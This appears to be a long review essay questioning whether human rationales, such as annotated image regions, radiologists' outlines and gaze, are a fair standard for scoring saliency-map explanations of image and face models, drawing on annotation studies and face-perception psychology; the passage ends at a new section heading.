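# Human rationales as a standard for judging machine explanations of perception

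## Machine explanations, human rationales and the case for comparing them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that studies why a trained model gave a particular answer. Much of the work concerns pictures. A neural network can name the animal in a photograph, or decide that two photographs show the same person, but nobody can tell why by looking at the millions of numbers inside it. Researchers have therefore published hundreds of explanation methods, which are programs that identify the parts of a picture behind a model's answer. Two methods can identify different parts of the same picture, so researchers need a way to decide which to trust. A popular way is to ask people which parts matter and measure how closely each method agrees with them. Whether this test is fair depends on how people perceive things, how much of their perception they can report, and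 whether the model works in a similar way.

### Models, maps and rationales

An image classifier takes one picture, scores every label in a fixed list, and picks the label with the highest score. A face matcher takes two pictures and decides whether they show the same person. In the usual design, as *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) describes it, a network turns each face into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the system compares the two embeddings to get a single similarity score. A high enough score counts as a match. The designers specify nothing about noses or eyebrows, so the network learns in training what to use.

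A machine explanation is the output of a method for identifying what a model relied on to make a decision. For images, it is usually a saliency map, which gives each pixel or region an importance score and is usually shown as a coloured heatmap over the image. Gradient-based methods work backwards through the network to calculate how much a small change at each location would affect the output. Perturbation-based methods hide or blur parts of the image and measure how much the output changes. Both kinds of method can mislead. Zhang and Günther point out that placing a black square on an image adds sharp edges, which the model may process as features of some class. They also show that Grad-CAM, a well-known family of gradient-based methods, relies on the false assumption that each position in a network's late layers draws only on the pixels directly beneath it.

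A human rationale, the counterpart to a machine explanation, consists of the parts of an input that a person marks or names as the reason for a label. Marked regions, such as an outline around an elephant's trunk or a selection of grid squares, are the easiest kind to compare with a saliency map. Other rationales are lists of features, which may be ranked. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports a survey with 148 completed responses in which people named the anatomical features that matter most for recognising an animal, and separately picked the best of up to six saliency maps for its photograph. The two answers were related for some animals. People who named the elephant's trunk tended to favour one method's maps, while people who named the stripes of the tiger or zebra tended to favour another's.

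A rationale can also be a sentence. *VerLM* (2026) contains one-sentence explanations of face-matching decisions that mention an oval face shape, almond-shaped eyes and thick eyebrows. One mentions a small mole that supposedly does not matter.

Researchers use some data as human rationales even though nobody offered them as reasons. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) keeps an online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations, which includes tests that reuse existing annotations, such as object outlines or bounding boxes, as a stand-in for human reasoning. But an annotator who drew a box around a dog was only marking where the dog is. Scoring a saliency map against that box assumes that the dog's location is also the reason for the label "dog".

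### How the scores work

An overlap score measures how much a machine explanation and a human rationale mark the same parts of an input. For example, a photograph might be divided into a grid of 100 cells. A person marks 20 cells as the reason for the label, and the explanation method also marks 20, with 10 cells in common.

Precision is the share of the method's cells that the person also marked, here 10/20, or 0.5. Recall is the share of the person's cells that the method also marked, again 10/20, or 0.5. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.5. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of cells both marked by the number at least one marked, here 10 / (20 + 20 − 10), or 0.33.

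On a single picture, F1 and IoU carry the same information, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is the lower number unless both are 0 or 1. Similar names can refer to different scores, however. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, uses "IoU-F1" for the F1 obtained from IoU by this formula. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses almost the same name for a different calculation. It counts a passage that people marked as found only if some passage from the method overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5, then computes F1 from the passages found and missed. The grid example scores 0.5 under the first definition and 0 under the second, if each side's 20 cells are treated as one passage.

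The number of cells a method marks also affects the result, as some variations on the same grid show. The person's 20 cells stay the same in each.

| What the method marks | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cells, 10 of them the person's | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 cells, all of them the person's | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| All 100 cells | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
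| 20 random cells, 4 of them the person's (the average) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

A method that marks five cells, all inside the person's region, scores lower than one that places half its cells outside it. A method that marks the whole picture, and so explains nothing, still gets an F1 of 0.33. A saliency map has a graded score for every pixel, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off before counting marked cells, and that choice changes the result. Some researchers avoid the choice by correlating the graded scores with a graded human map. For rationales written as sentences, researchers usually use BLEU and ROUGE, scores from language processing that count the words and phrases two texts share.

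The pointing game, introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), ignores size. A saliency map scores a hit if its highest point lies on the object that annotators outlined, and the hit rate is the share of maps that score a hit. The experiments included a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, this baseline scored 69.5% and the best real method 85.1%. On a harder subset, where the object was small and something from another category was also in view, the baseline scored 42.6% and the best method 72.3%. A hit rate of 75% could therefore be weak or impressive, and readers need the baseline's score to tell which.

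### How common the practice is

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model relied on. The field has largely adopted these terms. An overlap score measures plausibility, because its formula compares only the person's cells with the method's cells and takes no input from the model itself.

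Researchers still often use plausibility to evaluate explanations. Nauta and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve leading conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. A third of these papers supported the method with only anecdotal evidence, and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite that review to show that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation (37.6%) used plausibility, more than used any other of the review's twelve criteria.

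That count probably overstates the number of comparisons with people, because the review's matching category, "coherence", also includes papers that compared one explanation method with another. But 73 of the papers measured only a single property, and often their only quantitative evidence was agreement with expectations. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners in which eight (32%) chose an explanation method for its plausibility. The sample is small, but it suggests that reliance on plausibility extends beyond academic papers.

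*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a more recent and larger review, collected 362 publications that proposed a way of evaluating explanations, or a variant of one, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a ground truth that comes with the dataset; the next largest has 75. DFKI's catalogue, the online version of the review, lists 69 of the 119 under human-annotated data and 50 under synthetic data, where the experimenters build the inputs themselves and so know which feature determines the label. It classifies comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility and comparisons with synthetic datasets as tests of fidelity, the review's word for faithfulness. Because the review left out papers that merely reuse an existing test, the 119 measures how often researchers have devised such tests,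 not how often they run them.

The practice is also current in medicine. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations of medical-imaging systems, scores heatmaps by how much they overlap with the lesions people have marked. One method, Ablation CAM, scores well above another, Eigen CAM. The framework correctly classifies this as a measure of plausibility. But a hospital that preferred Ablation CAM because it wanted to know which parts of an image its model uses would need a further reason to think that the model uses the lesions.

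### The argument from agreement to truth

Jin and colleagues trace the appeal of the comparison to a habit from ordinary machine learning. Researchers score a model's predictions against human labels because the model's job is to reproduce them. An explanation would have to be scored against the model's own decision process, but that process is hard to observe, which is why explanations are wanted, so researchers use human explanations instead. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* states openly that strong overlap with human rationales is a good sign that a method has selected sensible ones. The same passage adds that similarity to human rationales may be desirable even where an explanation departs from the network's actual reasoning, but that is a separate goal and does not support the idea that the similar explanation is the true one.

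Most users of overlap scores leave the reasoning implicit. In full it needs four premises.

1. Annotators give stable answers: the same person on another day, or another competent person, would mark much the same parts.
2. What a person used to reach the label can be stated as a set of parts, each with some weight.
3. The person can report which parts those were.
4. The model relied on the same parts as the person.

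Supposedly, then, a machine explanation describes the model more accurately the closer it comes to the human rationale.

Suppose a face matcher reports a match, a saliency map highlights the eyes, and an annotator also marks the eyes. If another annotator would have marked the mouth, there is no fixed standard for judging the map, and its score depends on who did the annotation. If people perceive faces as wholes, an annotation such as "mostly the eyes, a little of the nose" may not describe anything in the annotator's perception. Even if perception does divide into parts, the annotation could be wrong, because the annotator may have relied on the jawline while sincerely believing it was the eyes. And if the annotation is right but the matcher used the hairline, an accurate map would highlight the hairline and score lower for it.

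These failures are independent, which makes them easy to miss. Annotators who share a mistaken belief about how they recognise faces will agree closely with each other. High agreement therefore supports the premise about stability but not the premise about reporting.

The argument's premises need not hold perfectly, because its conclusion only compares methods. If careless annotators mark a few wrong cells at random, then over thousands of pictures every method's score falls by a similar amount and their order stays mostly the same. A consistent bias is a bigger problem because adding more pictures does not remove it. If people name the eyes more often than they use them, for example, every method that favours eyes scores higher than it should.

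Each premise appears in some form in the literature. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) finds an implicit assumption in language processing that people can give valid explanations and that these can serve uniformly as ground truth. A public leaderboard in that field already ranked models against human rationales. This assumption covers the premises of stability and accurate reporting. The premise about parts closely resembles what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which they describe without endorsing. It holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg are discussing models, but a person who fills in a grid of important cells has to make the same assumption about human perception.

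According to DFKI's catalogue, the central assumption behind comparisons with a dataset's ground truth is that an accurate prediction implies the model followed the intended rationale. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reflects this assumption by scoring explanations only on inputs that the model labelled correctly, which it describes as standard practice. Excluding wrong answers is sensible, because hardly anyone would expect a model to reach one by using the right parts of a picture. But a correct answer does not show that the model used the same parts a person would, because a picture usually offers more than one way to reach it.

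### A report or a justification

All of this treats a rationale as a report of what went on in somebody's head, but a rationale can also be read as a justification for the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it and so helps to justify it. The reason that moved the ministers may be that some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, which would explain how the tax came about. Someone who asks "What was the reason for the tax?" could want either answer. The entry deals with actions and sets aside reasons for belief, but the distinction applies fairly easily to labels.

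Suppose a birdwatcher recognises a species at a glance from its general look. When a companion asks how, the birdwatcher points to the pale bar on the wing, which the field guide gives as the distinguishing mark. This answer is false as a report of what caused the judgment, but it justifies the label well and is more useful for most purposes than the true report would be.

Annotation projects seldom make clear which kind of explanation they want. Tan quotes one that asked people to justify why a film review is positive by marking the words that would tell someone to see the film. An annotator could do this without thinking about their own mental processes. But Tan also observes that explaining a label often requires people to report how their minds arrived at it, which is different from applying an agreed guideline. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social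 Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion as one purpose of human explanation, alongside teaching, checking someone's understanding and assigning blame.

The difference matters because the premises about parts and about reporting bear mainly on rationales as reports. If a rationale is a justification, the annotator need not have seen the face in parts or know how they reached the judgment. They only have to be right about what supports the label. A weaker version of the premise about parts still applies, because the support must lie somewhere a person can mark. The evidence for an object label such as "dog" is usually in the region the object occupies, but it is much less clear which regions of two photographs support the judgment that they show the same person. Zhang and Günther face a form of this problem with non-matching pairs. Because it is hard to tell by eye which regions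 of two different people should count as the most dissimilar, they show dissimilarity maps for reference only and analyze only similarity maps.

If rationales are read as justifications, the argument therefore needs to assume much less about human psychology. It depends more on the premise about the model, which must now be that the model relied on whatever makes the label correct. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two notions of ground truth: the features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data, and the features that influenced the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned the correct relationship. A good justification identifies the features responsible for the label, while a machine explanation is supposed to identify those that influenced the model. Even a dataset of flawless justifications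 would contain no information about whether these are the same features.

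## How human rationales are collected and how far annotators agree

The argument for overlap scores requires annotators to give stable answers, and whether they do depends heavily on the task. A worker who paints the informative parts of a photograph under time pressure and a radiologist who outlines a diseased lung both produce "human rationales", but they are answering different questions, and people agree far more on some of these questions than on others.

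### From training data to answer key

Researchers first collected rationales for text, to train classifiers rather than to test explanations. In 2007 Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko trained a text classifier on labels and "annotator rationales", the passages that people had marked as support for each label. Sen, Samory and colleagues point out in *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations* that the goal was still only to predict the label. Researchers could therefore judge the rationales by whether they made the classifier more accurate.

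*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined several text datasets with human rationales into a benchmark for models that explain their answers. It proposed separate measures for agreement with the human rationales and for faithfulness. The benchmark gave the rationales a new role as reference answers, but it cannot itself reveal errors in them.

The documentation was also incomplete. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, reviewed the seven datasets in ERASER. The published record for three of them described the annotators but omitted their detailed instructions, while the record for the other four gave the instructions but omitted the annotators' qualifications and pay.

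### What annotators of images do

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected VQA-HAT, a dataset for models that answer questions about pictures. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them a blurred picture with a question, such as how many players are visible. Workers rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen the parts that would help them answer the question.

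The researchers tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers had to find the answer themselves, so the parts they sharpened were a fairly direct record of what they had looked at. But they often stopped too early. Someone might find two players, type "2" and never uncover the third. In the second version, workers saw the correct answer and sharpened just enough for somebody else to answer the question. In the third, they also saw the sharp original. New participants then answered the questions using the partly sharpened pictures. They got 75.2% right with pictures from the first version, 78.7% with the second and 71.2% with the third, compared with 80.0% with the full picture.

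Das and colleagues chose the second version, which was sensible if the aim was to find useful regions. But workers who have already seen the answer are choosing evidence to show somebody else, so their maps record something closer to justifying an answer than to reaching one.

*Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) describes ClickMe, an online game in which a player sees a photograph labelled with its category and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A neural network is shown only the painted parts, and the round ends when it identifies the object or after seven seconds. *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017) introduced an earlier game, Clicktionary, which paired two human players instead, but matching players was too slow to cover more than a few hundred pictures.

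Players with a machine partner might learn what the machine responds to. Linsley and colleagues checked this with the 200 most frequent players, who apparently had not adapted to the network, since their success rate was 53.6% in both the first and second halves of their games. Researchers have since used ClickMe maps as a standard for comparing networks with people, for example in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022).

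Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked workers directly to draw a loop around the "salient area(s)" that explain the target object. The researchers merged ten workers' marks into one graded mask per picture, then deleted everything outside the object's outline to correct for imprecise drawing. This also deleted any deliberate marks on the surroundings. If a worker had recognised a distant boat partly by the water around it and marked the water, the final mask would not include that water.

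In medicine the annotators are specialists. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists outlined every instance of ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings for comparison and picked the most representative point for each. An outline shows only where a finding is, not how radiologists detect it. Saporta and colleagues mention that radiologists detect a collapsed lung partly by the absence of the normal lung pattern near the edge of the chest.

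Eye tracking records where people look as they make a judgment, without requiring them to explain it. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) compares saliency maps with radiologists' gaze on chest X-rays and finds that a model with built-in attention gates produces the most similar maps. Gaze data are costly to collect on a large scale. They are also ambiguous, because a radiologist may look closely at a shadow and then dismiss it.

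In *ExDDV*, Hondru, Hogea and colleagues (2025) had two paid annotators watch videos of manipulated faces, click on visible flaws and describe them in a sentence or two. The annotators typically described flaws such as jittering eyes or a second set of eyebrows.

| Collection | Size | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-HAT (Das and colleagues) | 59,849 pairs of question and picture; about 800 workers | Rank correlation of 0.62 |
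| ClickMe (Linsley and colleagues) | 472,946 maps of 196,499 pictures; 1,235 players | Rank correlation of 0.58 |
| Pooled masks (Mohseni and colleagues) | 1,100 pictures; ten workers for each | Visible in the mask, which is lighter where more workers marked |
| Chest X-ray outlines (Saporta and colleagues) | 902 X-rays; ten findings | Average IoU of 0.72 for the best finding, lower for the rest |
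| ExDDV (Hondru and colleagues) | 5,369 videos; 21,282 clicks | 54% of clicks match within 2 seconds and 75 pixels, on 100 shared videos |

### Marking with the answer in hand

The annotators in all five of these collections knew the right answer before they marked anything. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, note that this is typical of rationale datasets. In their study of text, they let annotators choose the label first, partly because people often make mistakes when they explain other people's choices.

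Telling annotators the label probably makes little difference for a photograph of a dog, since nearly everyone would have said "dog" anyway. It matters more when annotators could not have worked out the label themselves. Hondru and colleagues observe that people struggle to tell realistic modern fakes from real footage. Their annotators did not have to, because the software told them which video was fake and let them play the original beside it. They rated a fake as "hard" if they had to watch it at least twice or turn on the original to see what was wrong. A click on a hard fake may mark a difference that nobody would notice without the original.

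Such a click cannot show how the annotator detected the fake, because the annotator did not detect it. It can still be a good justification, because the flaw can be checked against the original footage, and a real flaw is a reason to call the video fake. It is a weaker standard for judging an automatic detector, which may rely on traces that no person can see.

The annotators also placed no clicks on real videos, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often a person who expects a flaw will click on a harmless shadow. An easy way to measure this would be to include some real videos labelled as fake, with no original to play.

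### What the agreement figures mean

The correlations for VQA-HAT and ClickMe measure how similarly two people's maps rank the locations in a picture. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. As with the pointing game, figures of around 0.6 need a baseline to show whether they are good.

Objects of interest tend to be near the middle of photographs. Das and colleagues drew an artificial map that favours the centre, and it correlated with the human maps at 0.46. Two people answering the same question about the same picture reached 0.62, so centre bias alone could account for much of their agreement. Linsley and colleagues compared maps that two players had made for two unrelated pictures. The similarity averaged 0.18, against 0.58 for maps of the same picture. They blurred the maps first, which helps near misses count as matches, but the gap is wide enough to show that players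 agreed about the particular picture and were not just painting the middle.

Radiologists agree much more on a point within a finding than on the finding's outline. In the data from Saporta and colleagues, the point that the second group chose fell inside the first group's outline more than 90% of the time for four of the ten findings. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a hit rate of 88.8% across 520 findings from the same benchmark. The average IoU between outlines was highest for an enlarged heart, at only 0.72. Saporta and colleagues suggest that the edges of many findings are a matter of clinical discretion, unlike the edges of a cat or a stop sign, and that radiologists in different places learn to draw them differently.

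Some of the overlap that remains comes from anatomy. The heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray, so two outlines of it will overlap even if one radiologist barely looks at the image. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tests for this by keeping each box the same size and moving it elsewhere, for example to the centre of the image. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the score is not evidence that a radiologist or model located the finding. On the X-rays from Saporta and colleagues, class activation mapping, a relative of Grad-CAM, beat this control on two of eight findings, and the three radiologists beat it on four to seven. So even for specialists, overlap on some findings did not clearly exceed what position alone would give.

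Qiu also describes ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection with 984 released boxes. A single radiologist drew each box after seeing a keyword from the patient's report. Because each finding has only one box, agreement between annotators cannot be calculated.

*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), which tests whether language models can locate findings on these X-rays, calls the radiologists' benchmark a performance ceiling. Saporta and colleagues, however, had already reported that Grad-CAM exceeded it on two findings, both of which affect the lung tissue. On these, Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped with the first group's outlines significantly more than the second group's outlines did. For one of the two, consolidation, Grad-CAM's score was 56% higher. It is unlikely that a coarse heatmap located consolidation more accurately than three radiologists. More probably, the two groups drew the boundary by different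 conventions, and the heatmap happened to be closer to the first group's.

In ExDDV, 54% of clicks matched within two seconds and 75 pixels, but this figure has no baseline for chance agreement. Some clicks would match by chance because a face fills only part of the frame and most flaws are around the eyes and mouth. The match rate falls to 35% with a tolerance of one second and 50 pixels, and rises to 76% with four seconds and 100 pixels.

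All of these figures compare different people. The premise also requires that one person would give the same answer twice, which Sen and colleagues list as an open question. Evidence on this is scarce for marked regions, but there is a little for labels. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, one radiologist judged twice whether the labels in two collections of chest X-rays were accurate. The two rounds matched on 92% of the X-rays from one collection and 56% from the other. But the radiologist called 81% of the second collection's labels accurate in the first round and 77% in the second, so the rounds must have matched on at least 58%. The 56% must either contain an error or count something finer than accurate or inaccurate. Either way, an expert does not always give the same answer twice, and a boundary leaves more room to vary than a label.

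### Instructions, pay and screening

Sen and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to ask for a rationale. Some projects collect all the evidence for a label, and others collect only enough to support it. If two annotators are asked for enough evidence that a photograph shows an elephant, one may mark the trunk and the other the ears. Both would be right, even though their marks don't overlap at all. If they were asked for all the evidence, both would mark the trunk and the ears. Das and colleagues add that there is no well-defined smallest region that a person needs, because one can always black out a few more pixels and people will usually still manage.

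Chiang and Lee measured how much the wording of instructions affects what annotators mark, using 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions. They gave carefully selected workers seven instructions for the same texts. Four were vague and asked for words or parts that "support" the answer or are "critical" for predicting it. Two added worked examples, with short marks in one set and long phrases in the other. The last was precise and asked workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

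On the film reviews, workers who applied the removal test marked 21% of the words on average, while those who had seen the examples with long phrases marked 45%. Workers with the same instruction agreed most when that instruction was the removal test. Worked examples did not improve agreement, and workers with different instructions mostly agreed poorly. The common-sense questions were shorter, workers agreed more on them under every instruction, and most of the patterns from the film reviews did not reappear.

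The choice of instruction can also change which explanation method scores best. Chiang and Lee compared five methods with each set of marks using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the methods, Gradient and Integrated Gradient, are gradient-based.

| Instruction to the annotators | Gradient | Integrated Gradient |
|---|---|---|
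| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mark parts that support the answer | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Mark words that support the answer | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark parts, after seeing examples with long phrases | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The model, the reviews and each method's importance scores for the words stayed the same. Only the instruction to the annotators changed, and this changed which method scored best. With 100 reviews, the differences of 0.03 could be chance. The drop from 0.47 to 0.34 is harder to attribute to chance, and it is larger than many of the gaps that lead researchers to prefer one method over another.

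Pay also affects what annotators mark, though less obviously. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so workers gain by finishing quickly. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages workers to sharpen as little of the image as possible. ClickMe players earned more points the sooner the network recognised the object, and the top scorers won gift cards. Both arrangements reward annotators for quickly marking enough evidence to identify the object, rather than all of it. A saliency map that correctly shows a model using both an elephant's trunk and its ears then scores lower because the annotator had no time to paint one of them.

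Screening removes the worst work. Chiang and Lee admitted only workers whose earlier employers had approved a minimum share of their tasks. When the minimum was 80%, about 17% of the submissions for the common-sense questions had no words marked, although the instructions said that these would be rejected. When it was 95%, about 1.7% had none. Some of the remaining workers still marked only the first word of each text, or marked words apparently at random, so Chiang and Lee selected reliable workers by hand for their main experiments. They tried not to favour any particular pattern of marking, but a researcher who keeps the annotators whose marks look sensible risks selecting people who agree with each other and with the researcher.

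### Who does the marking

Careful annotators given the same instructions may still disagree because of their backgrounds. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited 744 people in six groups, defined by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or white). The participants labelled short texts and marked the words they based each label on. The researchers compared these marks only on texts where all six groups had chosen the same label, about 42% of the total.

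The marks still differed between groups. Young Black annotators agreed least with the others, especially on the two sets of reviews. Jakobsen and colleagues also extracted explanations from 16 language models and found that, on the reviews, these mostly agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones of the same ethnicity. Averaged over the models, the F1 score against human marks was 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, nearly a fifth of the score. Recruiting older annotators could therefore raise an explanation method's score without improving the method.

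The study collected only one annotation per text from each group, so we can't calculate how much members of the same group disagree. That makes it hard to tell how much of the variation comes from differences between groups and how much from differences between individuals. The group differences were also slight on the common-sense questions. But for the stability premise, it hardly matters whether the variation comes from age, ethnicity or personal habit, because people who agreed completely on the label gave different reasons for it.

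### What pooling can and cannot remove

The natural reply is to collect marks from many people and average them. If each annotator's marks are the right answer plus some random error, the errors cancel out. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate how quickly this happens. If the maps of two single annotators correlate at r, the averages of two separate panels of n annotators should correlate at about

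nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two individuals' maps correlate at 0.6, roughly the level in VQA-HAT and ClickMe, the average maps from two panels of ten people should correlate at 0.94. Ten annotators per picture, as in the masks from Mohseni and colleagues, should give a very stable average. ClickMe has only about 2.4 maps per picture, so its typical map is considerably noisier.

Pooling annotations reduces errors from shaky hands, stray clicks and the occasional worker who is not trying, but it does not remove a bias that the workers share. If an instruction leads all of them to mark long phrases, adding more workers will make the average more precise without correcting that bias.

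Real differences between annotators are easy to mistake for noise. Ten people might mark the parts of a face that told them who it was, with five marking only the eyes and five only the mouth. Of the 45 possible pairs of people, 20 have identical marks and 25 have marks that do not overlap, so the average IoU is 0.44. Ten other people who all used the eyes but marked them loosely would have the same average if each pair's IoU were about 0.44.

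Averaging helps with the loose markers, because their errors scatter and the eyes stand out. With the divided panel, it produces a map that gives half weight to the eyes and half to the mouth, which matches none of the ten people's markings. If the researcher counts every region that at least half the panel marked, a saliency map showing both the eyes and the mouth gets an F1 of 1, while one showing only the eyes, as five of the people marked, gets 0.67. If six people had marked the eyes and four the mouth, the same rule would leave out the mouth.

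The spread of agreement across pairs of annotators distinguishes a divided panel from a panel of loose markers. Loose markers all agree moderately, while a divided panel has pairs that agree perfectly and pairs that do not agree at all. Researchers need the individual marks to see this spread, and a dataset that contains only pooled masks does not include them. Adding annotators does not reveal the division, because the Spearman–Brown formula depends only on the average correlation, whatever its cause. A large divided panel therefore also gives a stable result, since another large panel from the same population would split in the same way and produce the same map.

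Sen and colleagues call for ways of combining rationales that preserve individual differences. Chiang and Lee's scoring method partly does this. They compare each explanation with three annotators' rationales separately and keep the highest score, so an explanation that closely matches one person's rationale does not lose points because others used different words. However, the highest of three scores depends partly on luck, and using it somewhat inflates every method's score.

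### Reliability and validity

The measurements so far concern reliability, which is whether a procedure gives the same answer again, rather than validity, which is whether the answer is right. Low reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of measurement, if two annotators' maps correlate at 0.6, neither can be expected to correlate with the truth at more than the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77. Annotators who agree closely can still share a mistake, so high reliability does not guarantee validity.

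The standard for a correct rationale depends on whether it is a justification or a report. Some of these collections have been tested as justifications, with good results. In VQA-HAT, people who saw only the sharpened regions answered nearly as well as people who saw the whole picture. Linsley and colleagues flashed pictures for 400 milliseconds at 120 people, who had to decide whether each one contained an animal. People reached their best performance when they could see only the most important parts of the maps painted by ClickMe players, about 6% of the picture. A comparison group, which saw the regions that attract attention when people look at a picture with no task in mind, reached its best performance only with the full picture.

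That does not show that the players used those parts themselves. They saw the whole photograph with the answer written above it, and could have recognised the object from its overall shape before painting anything. Linsley and colleagues found that players almost always painted the faces of animals, even those of snakes, which are hardly prominent. Players may agree on this very reliably, but many people would surely recognise a snake from its long, legless body with the head hidden. Asking more people to paint the snake would only confirm that they paint the head. To find out which part they use to recognise it, an experimenter has to hide the head, or reveal random patches of the picture as in the Bubbles method, and see when recognition fails.

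## Whether perception of a face can be divided into important parts

Hiding the snake's head gives a simple measure of how much the head matters only if the head contributes the same amount whatever else is in view. Any rationale that marks or ranks parts depends on the same assumption. Psychologists have tested this assumption most thoroughly with faces, where it is often wrong.

### Faces turned upside down

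Turning a photograph upside down doesn't change the features or the distances between them. Yin (1969), in *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, tested how much it harms memory for faces and for other things people normally see upright. In the main experiment, 26 adults studied 40 pictures for three seconds each. They then saw 24 pairs of pictures and chose the one in each pair that they had seen before. After four rounds, each person had judged 12 upright pairs and 12 upside-down pairs for each kind of picture.

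| Pictures | Average errors upright (of 12) | Average errors upside down (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Stick figures in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 |
| Aeroplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |

Guessing would produce six errors. Faces were the easiest pictures upright and the hardest upside down. Because performance on an easy task has more room to get worse, Yin ran another experiment with drawings of faces and of period costumes, in which the costumes were easier. Inversion still increased errors more for faces, from 1.35 to 2.69 out of nine, than for costumes, from 0.48 to 0.78.

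This inversion effect does not by itself show that people perceive a face as a whole, because they might read the eyes, nose and mouth separately and have had little practice at doing so upside down. Yin accepted that the experiments could not settle the matter, but mentioned the participants' own reports as a clue. They said that they had looked for a distinguishing feature in most of the pictures but had mainly tried to get a general impression of the faces. None reported being able to get that impression when a face was upside down. A test that did not rely on participants' accounts of what they did was still needed.

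### Half-faces that fuse

Young, Hellawell and Hay (1987), in *Configurational Information in Face Perception*, joined the top half of one familiar face to the bottom half of another. When the halves line up, they fuse into what looks like a new person, and viewers have trouble identifying the person in either half. This composite face effect disappears when the picture is upside down. Inversion made the halves easier to recognise, although it makes ordinary faces harder to recognise, so lack of practice with upside-down features cannot explain the result.

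Carey and Diamond (1994), in *Are Faces Perceived as Configurations More By Adults than by Children?*, repeated the experiment with 12 adults and 40 children, who saw photographs of their own colleagues or classmates. Participants practised naming the top halves alone, which they found very easy. They then saw each top half with somebody else's bottom half, either lined up or shifted to the side, and had to name the top half as quickly as possible.

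With upright faces, participants took an average of 1,222 milliseconds to respond when the halves lined up and 1,024 when they did not. With upside-down faces, the times were 1,165 and 1,126 milliseconds and did not differ reliably. The averages for adults alone imply that lining up the halves slowed responses by 148 milliseconds for upright faces and 8 for upside-down ones, but with so few adults, the difference between these delays fell just short of statistical significance. Six-year-olds showed the effect as strongly as adults.

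The two comparisons rule out simpler explanations. A shifted bottom half is still an upright, recognisable piece of somebody else's face, so its presence alone does not cause the delay. The unbroken outline does not cause it either, because an upside-down composite has one too. Besides slowing naming, the bottom half can change how people judge the age, gender, expression or attractiveness of the top half, as in experiments reviewed in *The Composite Face Illusion* (Murphy, Gray and Cook, 2017).

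Changing one part of a face can make other parts look different, so a rationale can mark the wrong part. Suppose an annotator compares two photographs whose top halves are identical, pixel for pixel, but whose bottom halves differ. The faces look like different people, and even the eyes look different, so the annotator marks the eyes as the reason for answering "different people". A saliency map that correctly highlighted the bottom halves would not overlap with the annotator's marks.

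### A nose alone and a nose in a face

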